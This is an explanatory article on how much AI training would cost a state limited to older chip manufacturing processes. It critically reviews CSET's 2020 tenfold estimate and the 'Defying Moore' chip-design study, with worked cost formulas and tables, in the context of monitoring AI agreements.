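# What AI compute costs on older and leading chip processes

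## Process nodes, wafers and the cost of a training FLOP

Companies train AI systems on specialised chips, and nearly all of the best ones come from a handful of factories that run the newest manufacturing processes. Many other factories run older processes, whose chips do less arithmetic per square millimetre of silicon and per watt of power, so the same training takes more chips and more electricity. How much would that training cost a state that could make chips only on an older process?

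The cost of training AI on older chips matters for international agreements to limit AI. Such an agreement would probably rely on monitoring the supply chain for advanced chips, because few companies are involved in it. A state that meant to cheat might make its chips outside that supply chain, in older factories. Monitors could mostly ignore those factories only if training on their chips were prohibitively expensive.

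### From wafer to working chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The fab deposits, patterns and etches one layer of material after another, shining light through a patterned plate called a photomask to mark out each layer. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from an AI policy think tank, describes hundreds of steps. The finished wafer usually goes to another plant, which cuts it into rectangular dies, tests them and packages the good ones. For most AI chips, packaging includes mounting the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

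Yield is the share of dies that work. The H100, a 2022 chip from NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, has a die of 814 mm². About 63 whole H100 dies fit on a 300 mm wafer, which has an area of about 70,700 mm². Dividing the areas gives 87, but some of the wafer is wasted at its round edge. Each good die accounts for a fiftieth of the wafer's cost at a yield of 80%, and a twenty-fifth at 40%. Designers put spare processing blocks on the die so that a few dead ones don't make it unsellable. The full H100 die has 144 blocks, and NVIDIA sells its main version with 132 switched on.

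A chip design is also specific to one process, because the designer lays it out to fit the rules the fab supplies for that process. A state with a 28nm fab therefore could not print an H100 at a larger size. It would need a new design, which takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, and it would have to spread the one-off design cost over the chips it made. A $100 million design adds $1,000 per chip in a run of 100,000, or $100 per chip in a run of a million.

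### Mature, older and leading nodes

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a number of nanometres. The number once referred to a physical feature of the transistor but is now only a label. If it were still a real length, going from 28nm to 5nm would have multiplied transistor density by about 31. NVIDIA's M40, a 28nm chip, has about 13 million transistors per square millimetre, while the H100, made on a 5nm-class process, has about 98 million, or 7.4 times as many.

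According to Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, a study of Chinese chipmaking, the 2023 conditions on US chip subsidies define legacy chips as 28nm and larger, while the 2022 US export controls treat logic chips at 16/14nm and below as leading edge. Draft AI treaties set their own node thresholds. Here, "mature node" has its usual legal meaning of 28nm and larger. "Older node" means 12nm and larger, which includes the 16/14/12nm generation that the export controls count as leading edge. "Leading node" means the newest processes in volume production, which in 2026 are the 3nm and 2nm classes, although most AI chips now in use were made on 5nm-class or 3nm-class processes.

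The 7nm class falls between these groups because of lithography, the printing step, and is always named separately. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the most advanced processes depend on machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Mature nodes need only the previous kind of machine, which prints with deep ultraviolet light. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used that older equipment to make 7nm phone processors for Huawei. Mature capacity is plentiful and widely spread. Rhodium Group put China's share of world legacy production at about 31% at the end of 2023, up from 17% in 2015.

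### Peak speed, useful speed and five reference chips

Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers), which means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

A chip's peak speed can be calculated from its number of arithmetic units, the operations each performs per clock tick, and its clock rate. The V100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017 on a 12nm process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, has 640 matrix units. On each clock tick, every unit multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The clock runs at 1.53 billion ticks per second. Multiplying 640 by 128 by 1.53 billion gives 125 trillion FLOP/s, the figure in NVIDIA's white paper on the chip (NVIDIA, 2017).

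NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, but that figure is for calculations that use sparsity, a feature that skips zeros when they fall in a set pattern. Without sparsity the speed halves, according to a datasheet footnote (NVIDIA, 2024). Ordinary training works on dense matrices, so the relevant figure is 989 trillion FLOP/s, which is one H100-equivalent of computing capacity.

Training runs fall well short of their chips' peak FLOP/s because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a run achieves.

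| Chip | Node | Year | Die area (mm²) | Transistors (billion) | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s (trillion, dense) | Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M40 | 28nm | 2015 | 601 | 8.0 | none listed (6.8 at 32-bit) | 250 |
| V100 | 12nm | 2017 | 815 | 21.1 | 125 | 300 |
| A100 | 7nm | 2020 | 826 | 54.2 | 312 | 400 |
| H100 | 5nm class | 2022 | 814 | 80 | 989 | 700 |
| Rubin | 3nm | 2026 | about 1,600 (two dies) | 336 | 4,000 | 1,800 |

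The V100, A100 and H100 are easy to compare because they have almost the same area, close to the largest die that a lithography machine can print. From V100 to H100, arithmetic per square millimetre rose 7.9-fold and arithmetic per watt rose 3.4-fold, so on these chips the older node's disadvantage is larger in silicon area than in electricity. Part of both gains comes from smaller transistors (the process effect) and the rest comes from better arrangements of transistors (the design effect).

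The M40 is a poor guide to what 28nm can do, because its performance reflects how designers worked in 2015 as much as the process. On paper, the H100 does 52 times as much arithmetic per watt, but the M40 has no matrix units. It has 3,072 general-purpose cores, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle on 32-bit numbers. NVIDIA (2016) could still market it as the world's fastest accelerator for deep learning training, because NVIDIA's first matrix units came later, with the V100. The V100's general-purpose cores reach 15.7 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, while the matrix units on the same die reach 125 trillion with 16-bit inputs. Anyone designing an AI chip for a 28nm fab today would include matrix units.

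Rubin, NVIDIA's current flagship, joins two dies in one package. NVIDIA gives the total as 336 billion transistors, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the process as TSMC's 3nm. The die area is approximate, as HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 mm². The power figure is the least certain entry in the table. NVIDIA assumed 1,800 W per chip for performance comparisons in its June 2026 datasheet, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports an unofficial rating of 2,300 W. NVIDIA also quotes 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, which is 2,500 W per chip including everything else in the building. That count assumes power-saving settings, so it does not rule out the higher rating. Rubin does 57% more 16-bit arithmetic per watt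 than the H100 at 1,800 W, but only 23% more at 2,300 W.

Sixteen-bit arithmetic is the fairest basis for comparing these chips, but it understates the advantage of the newest, Rubin. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits and almost nine times as fast at 8 bits, a format that developers can also use for much of a training run. The V100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, but number formats are a design choice, and a designer could include an 8-bit mode in a chip made on an older process.

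### The cost formula

The cost of training has two parts, the hardware and the electricity, and both spread over all the useful arithmetic that the hardware does in its working life:

**Cost per FLOP = (system cost + watts × facility overhead × hours × electricity price) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds of use)**

System cost covers the chip, its memory and packaging, and its share of the design, server and network costs. Facility overhead is the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Most of the rest is used for cooling or lost in power equipment.

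Every worked example assumes 40% utilisation, four years of continuous use, electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour and a facility overhead of 1.3. Three of these are round assumptions, but there is some evidence for the four years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Developers stopped using those chips for frontier training because better ones had arrived. A state without access to better chips might well run its hardware for longer, which would lower the hardware cost per FLOP but leave the electricity cost per FLOP unchanged.

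Assuming equal utilisation favours the older chip. It takes about eight V100s to match the peak throughput of one H100, and more chips have more data to pass between them. If utilisation were 30% on the older cluster and 40% on the newer one, the older chip's cost per FLOP would rise by a third.

The examples also assume that each chip draws its full rated power, which an operator can often avoid. NVIDIA (2017) suggested that a V100 might keep 75–85% of its performance on 50–60% of its power. By NVIDIA's early estimate, a version of the newer H100 that draws half the power delivers 65% of the full version's performance on a basket of applications. Running chips at lower power therefore reduces the energy used per operation on both older and newer chips, though not always equally.

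This example applies the formula to an H100, leaving out the server and network for simplicity. Four years is 35,040 hours, or about 126 million seconds. At 40% of its peak, the chip performs 5 × 10²² useful FLOP in that time. It draws 700 W, or 910 W with overhead, and so uses about 31,900 kilowatt-hours, costing $2,550. Epoch AI gives the chip's release price as $34,000. The total is $36,550, or 73 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, and electricity makes up only 7% of it.

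### The node penalty and its baseline

The node penalty is the cost per useful training FLOP on an older node divided by the cost on a leading node. A penalty of 3 means the same training costs three times as much on the older node. The H100 often represents the leading node because its price and specifications are well known, although its process is no longer the newest.

The definition doesn't specify whether the denominator is the leading chip's market price or its production cost, and the choice can reverse the result. Buyers pay the market price, which includes NVIDIA's margin. The production cost is far lower because it excludes every company's margin.

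Suppose a state makes a chip equal to the V100 on its own 12nm line for $2,000, and an H100 costs $4,000 to produce. Both figures are invented for illustration and again exclude servers and networks. Over four years, the 12nm chip performs 6.3 × 10²¹ useful FLOP and uses $1,090 of electricity, so it costs 49 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Compared with an H100 at the market price of $34,000, the node penalty is 0.67, so the older chip is cheaper per FLOP. The penalty rises to 3.7 if the H100 is instead valued at its production cost, which brings its compute to 13 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP.

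The market price of leading chips is what an AI company without its own chips has to pay, so it is the right baseline for asking whether a state could match what such companies already spend. Production cost excludes the profit margin, so it isolates the handicap of the older process. It is also the better guide to how the state would fare against a rival that makes leading chips for its own use. Much of the difference between the state's production cost and NVIDIA's selling price is profit, so it is a mistake to attribute the whole difference to the process.

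The baseline also affects how much electricity prices matter. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost per FLOP by 7% for an H100 bought at the market price and by 35% for the state's 12nm chip. A state that makes its own chips cheaply avoids most of the hardware cost, so electricity is a larger share of what it still pays.

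## The case that older chips cost too much: CSET's 2020 estimate

The best-known argument that older chips are too expensive for AI training is mostly about the cost of electricity. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann made it in *AI Chips*, an April 2020 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argued that older AI chips have larger, slower transistors that use more power, so their energy costs "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels". They estimated that using such chips would raise overall costs at least tenfold, and concluded that developing cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art chips was virtually impossible.

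Khan and Mann were writing about export controls. The United States and a few allies controlled most of the leading factories, but withholding chips made there would hold back a rival only if older chips were a poor substitute. An AI agreement that monitors only the leading factories also depends on older chips being a poor substitute.

### Pricing one chip on nine processes

Khan and Mann imagined a single chip and priced it on every main process that TSMC had introduced from 90nm to 5nm. Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020) describes the steps. They based the chip on NVIDIA's P100, an AI chip from 2016 with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 mm², made on TSMC's 16nm process. The imaginary 5nm chip has the same area but 90.7 billion transistors. They then held the transistor count fixed, so the same chip takes up more silicon on each older process.

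Next they needed the price of a wafer, which TSMC does not publish. They worked it out from the company's accounts, in a calculation that Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, later retraced and criticised. (Scotten Jones's company sells cost models to the chip industry.) For 5nm the calculation goes as follows:

1. Building the fab costs $16,746 for each wafer it can process per year.
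2. The fab loses 25.29% of its value in a year, so each wafer uses up $4,235 of capital.
3. Depreciation made up 24.93% of TSMC's revenue between 2004 and 2018. Dividing $4,235 by 24.93% gives a wafer price of $16,988.

The result is what a customer pays TSMC, so it includes TSMC's operating profit (about 36% of revenue) but not the profit of the company that designs and sells the chip. CSET's baseline is therefore much closer to production cost than to market price.

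| Node | Mass production began | Price per wafer | Price per reference chip | Reference chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12nm | 2015 | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10nm | 2017 | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7nm | 2018 | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5nm | 2020 | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

The last column is the wafer price divided by the chip price. At 5nm, about 89 whole dies of 610 mm² would fit on a wafer, so 71 good ones implies a yield of around 80%. The 16/12nm chip is hypothetical. It would cover about 3,600 mm², more than four times the area of an H100 and too large to print in one piece. A designer would have to split it into about six dies the size of a P100, and the model leaves out the cost of connecting them.

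Design adds $108 to the cost of each 5nm chip, and packaging and testing add $80, bringing the total to $426. The last step is to add the cost of the electricity the chip uses each year.

The table's figures are a think tank's estimates, and TSMC never confirmed them, as 3DTested's *TSMC’s Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* points out. The table became widely known without that context. A blogger posted it in September 2020, and TechPowerUp's *Alleged Prices of TSMC Silicon Wafers Appear* (2020) treated the figures as TSMC's own pricing.

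### The silicon penalty is small

On these figures, the reference chip costs $331 at 16/12nm and $238 at 5nm, a silicon penalty of 1.4. A 5nm wafer holds about six times as many chips as a 16/12nm wafer but costs 4.3 times as much, which offsets most of its advantage. The 7nm version of the chip costs $5 less than the 5nm version.

The penalty is not dramatic at 28nm either. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists a rumoured price of $3,000 for a 28nm wafer in 2014. At the transistor density of NVIDIA's M40, about 13 million per square millimetre, that wafer would hold six or seven reference chips at about $470 each, twice the 5nm price.

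A tenfold difference in total cost therefore has to come mainly from electricity.

### What the tenfold figure compares

*Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), a short companion brief, states the claim most exactly. It says that over a typical life of three years, chips made with state-of-the-art technology are "at least 10 times more cost-effective" than similar chips made with old technology. An endnote defines state of the art as 16nm and below, which covered the four most advanced generations at the time.

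CSET counted 14nm and 12nm chips, including NVIDIA's 12nm V100, as state of the art. The tenfold figure compares that whole group with chips from larger nodes, so it is not the cost of falling back from 5nm to 14nm. It also doesn't show whether monitors could ignore a 14nm fab.

The penalty for 16/12nm against 5nm has to be worked out separately. If *s* is the older chip's hardware cost relative to the newer one's, *r* is its electricity use relative to the newer one's for the same work, and *e* is electricity's share of the newer chip's lifetime cost, then:

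**Node penalty = s × (1 − e) + r × e**

The silicon prices give *s*, if design and packaging costs rise in proportion to silicon costs. The efficiency trend in the CSET report gives an estimate of *r*. According to Leiphone, the report gives 2.6 years as the doubling time for processor efficiency since 2000. CSET also equates a thousandfold gain in efficiency with 26 years of progress in general-purpose chips, which is ten doublings at the same pace. Mass production at 5nm began about four and a half years after mass production at 16/12nm, so at this pace the older chip would use 3.3 times as much electricity.

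Two other figures provide a rough check on that number. TSMC's chief executive said that each new generation cuts power by 20–30%, so three generations would reduce power by a factor of 2.0 to 2.9. The H100 does 3.4 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as the V100, although part of that gain comes from better design.

The share *e* depends on how much power the 5nm chip draws. If it drew as much as an H100, which has slightly fewer transistors, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would be about four-fifths of its three-year cost. The table below also shows a share of one half, because an operator might run the chip at lower power or pay less for electricity.

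| Older node, against 5nm | Hardware ratio (s) | Electricity ratio (r) | Penalty if electricity is half the cost | Penalty if it is four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12nm | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 28nm | 2.0 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

These penalties are reconstructed from published trends and prices and are not CSET's own results. They suggest that 16/12nm chips cost two to three times as much per unit of work as 5nm chips, and that even 28nm chips cost less than ten times as much. The tenfold figure looks right for older processes. For 40nm, which dates from 2008, the electricity ratio is about 25, enough to push the penalty past 12 before adding the cost of the chips themselves. For 90nm, from 2004, the penalty would exceed 30.

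Some of the larger ratios in the two documents partly reflect the cost of using general-purpose processors instead of AI chips. CSET gives a single range, from tens to thousands of times the cost, for running an AI application on either outdated AI chips or general-purpose processors, although those are very different alternatives. Khan separates the two effects, estimating that newer manufacturing contributes a factor of at least 10 and specialising the chip for AI contributes another 10 to 1,000, for a combined 100 to 10,000. Only the first factor is a penalty for using an older process. A state with an old fab could make AI chips there, so it has no reason to fill it with general-purpose processors.

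*China's Bid To Lead Artificial Intelligence Chip Development within the Decade* (Gullett and Bleykhman, October 2020), a study for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, drew on CSET to argue that leading AI applications need advanced chips. It added that specialised chips designed for older nodes can still outperform chips meant for a wider range of uses, and that China had some capacity to make them. The thousandfold figures are therefore irrelevant to a state that designs its own specialised chips, although the study's caveat does not show that such chips can match a leading AI chip.

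### Does a transistor always do the same work?

Khan and Mann gave the reference chip the same number of transistors on every node, which assumes that a transistor does the same amount of work on each. The V100 (12nm) performs 5.9 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per billion transistors, and the A100 (7nm), one full manufacturing generation later, performs 5.8 trillion. The H100 (5nm) performs 12.4 trillion and Rubin (3nm) performs 11.9 trillion. The assumption therefore holds well from 12nm to 7nm and from 5nm to 3nm, but work per transistor more than doubled between the A100 and the H100.

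The premise is much less accurate for chips older than the V100, which introduced NVIDIA's matrix units. CSET used the P100, which had none, as its template. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 performs about 200 times as well as the P100, at 5.5 times the price after inflation. Transistor counts can't explain a gain that large, because even Rubin, a later chip, has only 22 times as many transistors as the P100. Most of the improvement must have come from matrix units, smaller number formats and other design changes.

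A fixed transistor count is therefore a fairly sensible choice for this question. Comparing actual P100 and GB300 chips would count everything designers have learned since 2016 against the older process, even though a state designing a chip now would know those things too. Fixing the count removes most of that design effect. It may remove slightly too much, because smaller transistors can also switch faster, so part of the H100's advantage per transistor could come from its process.

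The density figures are harder to defend. The reference chip has about 148 million transistors per square millimetre at 5nm, but the H100, on a 5nm-class process, has only 98 million. The 16nm figure of 25 million is realistic, since the 12nm V100 has 26 million. From the V100 to the H100, density rises 3.8-fold, less than the 4.3-fold rise in CSET's wafer prices. At those densities, a transistor would cost about a tenth less at 12nm than at 5nm, and the silicon penalty of 1.4 would disappear.

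Milind Shah of Google independently found that the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28nm and has stayed level since, as Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports. But buyers of AI chips want arithmetic, and the H100 does twice as much of it per transistor as the V100. At CSET's wafer prices, the V100's silicon costs 1.9 times as much per FLOP/s as the H100's.

### Errors in the wafer prices

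Jones objected that CSET had applied one set of financial ratios to every node. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years and its buildings over ten, so a new 5nm fab loses less than 20% of its value a year, not 25.29%. TSMC had fully written off its 90nm equipment long before 2020. Profit margins are also usually lower on new processes than on old ones. Jones concluded that CSET's prices were too low at 90nm and too high at 5nm, though not by an order of magnitude.

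Both errors make the older nodes look better than they should, so correcting them would strengthen CSET's case. With a depreciation rate of 20%, the 5nm wafer would cost about $13,400 and the reference chip $188. If the 16/12nm price stayed the same, the silicon penalty would rise from 1.4 to 1.8.

When the buyer owns the fab, the same critique weakens the case that older chips cost too much. Jones notes that the cost of manufacturing a wafer falls by more than half once the equipment is fully written off, and that foundries usually keep part of the saving as profit. A state with a paid-off 28nm line would pay only the manufacturing cost. CSET's foundry prices are those a TSMC customer would pay, and a state evading an agreement would be unlikely to buy from TSMC.

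### One power figure per node

The model's electricity estimate uses a single power figure for each node, but chips made on the same node can draw different amounts of power depending on how fast they run. According to 3DTested, a 5nm chip can run 15% faster than a 7nm chip at the same power, or use 30% less power at the same speed. The designer chooses between the two, and the operator can later reduce power by slowing the chip down. Judging by NVIDIA's figures for the V100, giving up a fifth of the speed can save close to half the power.

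Running chips more slowly to save electricity is more attractive on an older node, where silicon is a smaller share of the total cost. An operator could make extra chips and run them all at a lower speed. Leading chips can also run more slowly, so the extra cost of using older chips falls by less than their electricity bill does. The model leaves out this tradeoff between chips and electricity.

CSET also warned of "slowdowns" of at least tenfold. That is true of a single chip, but training uses many. A developer with ten times as many slow chips could finish in roughly the same time, apart from the time lost passing data between them. The slowdown is then already part of the cost, so counting it separately would count it twice.

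### What the total leaves out

The $426 for a 5nm chip covers silicon, design, packaging and testing. It doesn't cover servers, networking or high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI identifies as the most expensive part of a modern AI chip. These missing costs are large. At CSET's 16/12nm wafer price, the silicon in one P100 costs about $56, while Epoch AI gives the chip's launch price as $5,700. NVIDIA's profit accounts for some of the difference, and memory and other parts account for more.

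Leaving these items out could make the penalty look too large or too small. If both chips need the same memory for the same work, adding its cost brings the ratio closer to 1. Server and network costs depend more on the number of chips, so they add more to the older node's cost, since it takes several older chips to replace each leading one.

### Unaffordable for whom?

Khan and Mann were thinking of AI companies. Khan estimated that training DeepMind's leading systems, such as the Go-playing AlphaGo, cost between $5 million and $100 million, and noted that computing made up nearly 30% of OpenAI's costs in 2017. Most laboratories could not have afforded such projects at ten times the cost. Even a company that could afford to pay ten times as much as its competitors would lose to them.

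The commercial case against older chips still holds. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) describes a data centre with a fixed power supply, where newer chips would earn several times as much per kilowatt. Once the efficiency gap is wide enough, running the old chips no longer makes economic sense, even though the owner has already paid for them.

But this reasoning assumes that the owner can buy the newer chips. A state confined to an old process can't, so it has to decide whether the training is worth the full cost of the older chips, regardless of what a competitor pays. CSET's ratio measures how much more the state would pay. Calling that cost "unaffordable" is a further judgement about budgets, which Khan and Mann made for a different kind of buyer.

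### The inputs that have changed since 2020

Several inputs to CSET's 2020 estimate are now out of date. In 2020, 5nm was the newest process and had just entered mass production. The five-year write-off of TSMC's first 5nm equipment has since ended, and the leading edge has moved to 3nm and 2nm, where wafers cost considerably more. A 16/12nm fab, which Khan counted as state of the art, is now further behind the leading edge than it was then.

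Extending the old efficiency trend would be the wrong way to update the electricity estimate. If efficiency had kept doubling every 2.6 years, it would have risen 2.9-fold between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026. Rubin's actual gain at 16 bits is only 23% to 57%. At 8 bits the gain is roughly threefold, in line with the trend, but number formats don't depend on the chip process.

The reference chip, a P100 with six times the transistors, is the most outdated part of the estimate. It was a reasonable stand-in for a leading AI chip in 2020, when the V100 was still NVIDIA's best, but today's leading chips rely on matrix units, and memory is their most expensive part.

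## The case that better chip design closes most of the gap

CSET compared processes using the same number of transistors on each, so its estimate did not account for gains from arranging them better. *Defying Moore*, a 2025 article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that arrangement can matter more than transistor size. The researchers estimate that moving a chip from 12nm to 3nm speeds up typical AI work by at most 2.9 times. They also simulate a specialised 12nm chip that trains models faster, on average, than NVIDIA's 5nm H100. If they are right, monitors could not safely ignore a 12nm fab.

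### Why faster arithmetic gives a smaller overall gain

A chip spends only part of its time calculating. *Defying Moore* sorts the operations in AI training by what limits their speed:

- Compute-bound operations, mostly large matrix multiplications, are limited by the arithmetic units.
- Bandwidth-bound operations, such as adding two large tables entry by entry, are limited by how fast memory delivers data.
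- Latency-bound operations are small or irregular, such as looking up scattered entries in a table, and spend most of their time waiting for individual steps to finish.

A new process speeds up each kind by a different amount. The overall gain depends on how much of the old chip's running time each kind took:

**Speed-up = 1 ÷ (compute share ÷ compute gain + bandwidth share ÷ bandwidth gain + latency share ÷ latency gain)**

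The researchers estimate that a 3nm chip fits 6.7 times as many arithmetic units in the same area as a 12nm chip and can run each one 2.165 times as fast, which multiplies to a compute gain of 14.5. They assume no gain in memory bandwidth, because designers can attach high-bandwidth memory to older chips too. They try several values for the gain on latency-bound work, and the square root of the 6.7-fold area gain, about 2.6, reproduces their main result.

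They take large language models to be 64% compute-bound and, in the main case, 10% latency-bound, which leaves 26% bandwidth-bound. A job that takes 100 hours at 12nm then takes 34.3 hours at 3nm:

| Kind of work | Hours at 12nm | Gain | Hours at 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-bound | 64 | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| Bandwidth-bound | 26 | 1 | 26 |
| Latency-bound | 10 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

That is 2.9 times faster, whereas the researchers say people would traditionally expect an eightfold gain from three generations of Moore's law. Memory accounts for three-quarters of the remaining time, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would save only another 4.4 hours. The same method gives a speedup of 2.0 times from 12nm to 7nm and 2.6 times from 12nm to 5nm.

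The researchers checked the formula against two real chips, the 12nm V100 and the 7nm A100. They measured how the V100 divided its time on six standard AI tasks, predicted how much faster the A100 would be, and compared that with the actual speedup. For BERT, a language model, they predicted a speedup of 2.3 times and measured 2.1. The largest error was for a recommendation system, where they predicted 1.8 times and measured 1.2. The formula therefore works reasonably well for language models, though it tends to predict too large a gain. The check used the A100's real memory bandwidth, which is higher than the V100's, so it did not test the assumption that bandwidth stays the same.

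### A simulated 12nm rival to the A100 and H100

To measure how much better design can help, the researchers simulated an AI chip architecture called Galileo. It leaves out parts of a GPU that take up space but do little for AI, such as 64-bit arithmetic and the large stores of working data a GPU uses to handle thousands of tasks at once. Galileo is a grid of small cores, each with its own arithmetic units and a slice of the chip's fast memory. Because the data needed for each step of an AI program is known in advance, cores can send it to one another before it is requested, so the chip accesses external memory less often.

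*Defying Moore* compares two 12nm versions with NVIDIA's chips. The G7 is a match for the A100, and the G5 for the H100:

| | G7 (12nm) | A100 (7nm) | G5 (12nm) | H100 (5nm class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s (trillion) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Rated watts | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Average training speed against the NVIDIA chip | 2.2 times | – | 1.1 times | – |

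The G7 and A100 have almost the same peak speed, so the G7 gets its advantage by keeping its arithmetic units busier. This advantage is easier to get when the A100's units are often idle. On a large training run where the A100 already reached 40% utilisation, the G7 would need to reach about 85% to be 2.2 times as fast.

A G5 with the H100's peak speed would have been too large to print as a single die, so the researchers reduced its peak to 590 trillion FLOP/s. It is still 1.1 times as fast as the H100 on average, but it is slower at training BERT, the task most like training a modern language model. The researchers attribute this to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit numbers. A 12nm chip could also use them, but the comparison does not include an 8-bit G5.

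The H100 in this comparison is also a lower-power version. The 700-watt version peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s, two-thirds more than the G5. Rubin peaks at 4,000 trillion, about as much as seven G5s.

### How far to trust the simulation

The researchers recorded the operations that AI software performs on each task, then fed them into a model of Galileo's arithmetic, internal network and memory. They estimated area and power from published figures for similar components, scaled to 12nm. For the H100, which was released in 2022, they used results NVIDIA had published by November of that year. The comparison is therefore between an idealised chip and a real one running early software.

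The G7 would be a remarkable 12nm chip, with 4.2 times the V100's peak arithmetic per square millimetre. A faster clock, 2.4 GHz against 1.53 GHz, accounts for a factor of about 1.6, and a leaner layout would have to account for the remaining factor of 2.7. Some of the layout gain is plausible, because the V100 has a lot of circuitry that AI training doesn't need. But a faster clock usually uses more power, and the G7 also does 3.9 times as much arithmetic per watt as the V100.

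*Defying Moore* goes further on energy in use, claiming that the G7 trains with six times the A100's power efficiency and the G5 with three times the H100's. If every chip drew its rated power, the speeds in the table would make the G7 and G5 only 2.75 and 1.1 times as efficient. The rest must come from assumptions about how much power the chips draw while working, which only measurements on a physical chip could confirm.

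Memory is another weak point. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory for each of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A trillion-parameter model would fill 200 H100s or 500 G5s, before counting intermediate results. A large cluster has far more chips, so the model would fit, but splitting it into more pieces means more traffic between chips. The researchers simulated training on a single machine and left this traffic out. Having less memory does make each G5 cheaper, though.

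### A rival can use the same design

None of Galileo's advantages depends on a 12nm process. A company with access to a 5nm fab could build the same design at 5nm, and by the formula in *Defying Moore* it would run 2.6 times as fast. Since the 12nm G5 trains 1.1 times as fast as an H100, a 5nm version would train almost three times as fast as an H100. Better design makes training cheaper on both nodes, so the node penalty hardly changes.

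Better design still helps a state that wants a certain amount of computing, regardless of what a rival would pay for it. Doubling the useful work from each chip would halve the number of chips the state needed, but it would not help the state catch up with a rival that adopted the same improvements. A large, easy gain is also less likely to remain, because NVIDIA and its competitors have strong commercial reasons to look for one.

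*Defying Moore* calls software a significant hurdle for new chip designs, since existing AI software works best on GPUs, but suggests that developers may invest in alternatives where GPUs are scarce. They would be scarce in a state that had no access to leading chips. That state would also need time to develop its own design. The researchers estimate that a typical chip project takes about 18 months, from writing the detailed design to getting the first chips running.

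The 2.9 limit on the process effect also assumes that a 3nm designer would build the largest possible chip with too little memory bandwidth to keep it busy. The designer could instead shrink the 12nm chip to 3nm and keep its speed and memory the same. By the researchers' estimates, a transistor at 3nm costs half as much as at 12nm and uses 43% as much power. If the power figure applies at equal clock speeds, the 12nm version would cost twice as much in silicon and use 2.3 times as much electricity, whatever the mix of arithmetic and memory work.

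Those estimates come from sources published in 2017 and 2019, before any fab was mass-producing 3nm chips. The halved transistor cost also conflicts with Milind Shah's finding that the cost per transistor has been flat since 28nm. If Shah is right, the shrunken chip would use less electricity but save little or nothing on silicon.

### How much of large-model training is compute-bound?

The 2.9 figure depends heavily on the 64% compute-bound share. If the 12nm chip spent 90% of its time on compute-bound work and 10% on bandwidth-bound work, moving to 3nm would make training 6.2 times faster. The first two rows of the table below are the researchers' results, and the other two apply their formula to different shares.

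| Compute-bound share at 12nm | Latency-bound share | Gain at 7nm | Gain at 5nm | Gain at 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 64% | 10% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 72% (BERT, measured on a V100) | 3% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 0% | 2.7 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

Another problem is that the formula needs arithmetic's share of the time on the older chip, but the researchers calculated the 64% for BERT on a hypothetical 3nm chip twice as fast as the H100. Arithmetic is slower on the older chip, so it takes up more of the time. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on the 3nm chip, with 64 spent on arithmetic and 36 on memory. At 12nm, with the same memory bandwidth, the arithmetic would take 928 hours and the memory work would still take 36. The newer process would make the job 9.6 times faster, which is more than three times the published limit.

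The V100 measurement is a better input because it comes from a real 12nm chip. It gives a gain of 3.2 for BERT, close to the published figure. But BERT is small by current standards, and the compute-bound share rises with model size. The large version of BERT represents each word or word fragment with 1,024 numbers, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, uses 12,288. Matrix multiplication work grows with the square of this width, while entry-by-entry work grows in proportion to it. Making BERT 12 times as wide would therefore raise its compute-bound share from 72% to about 97%. This is a rough estimate, because larger multiplications also run more efficiently and some of the work depends on the length of the text.

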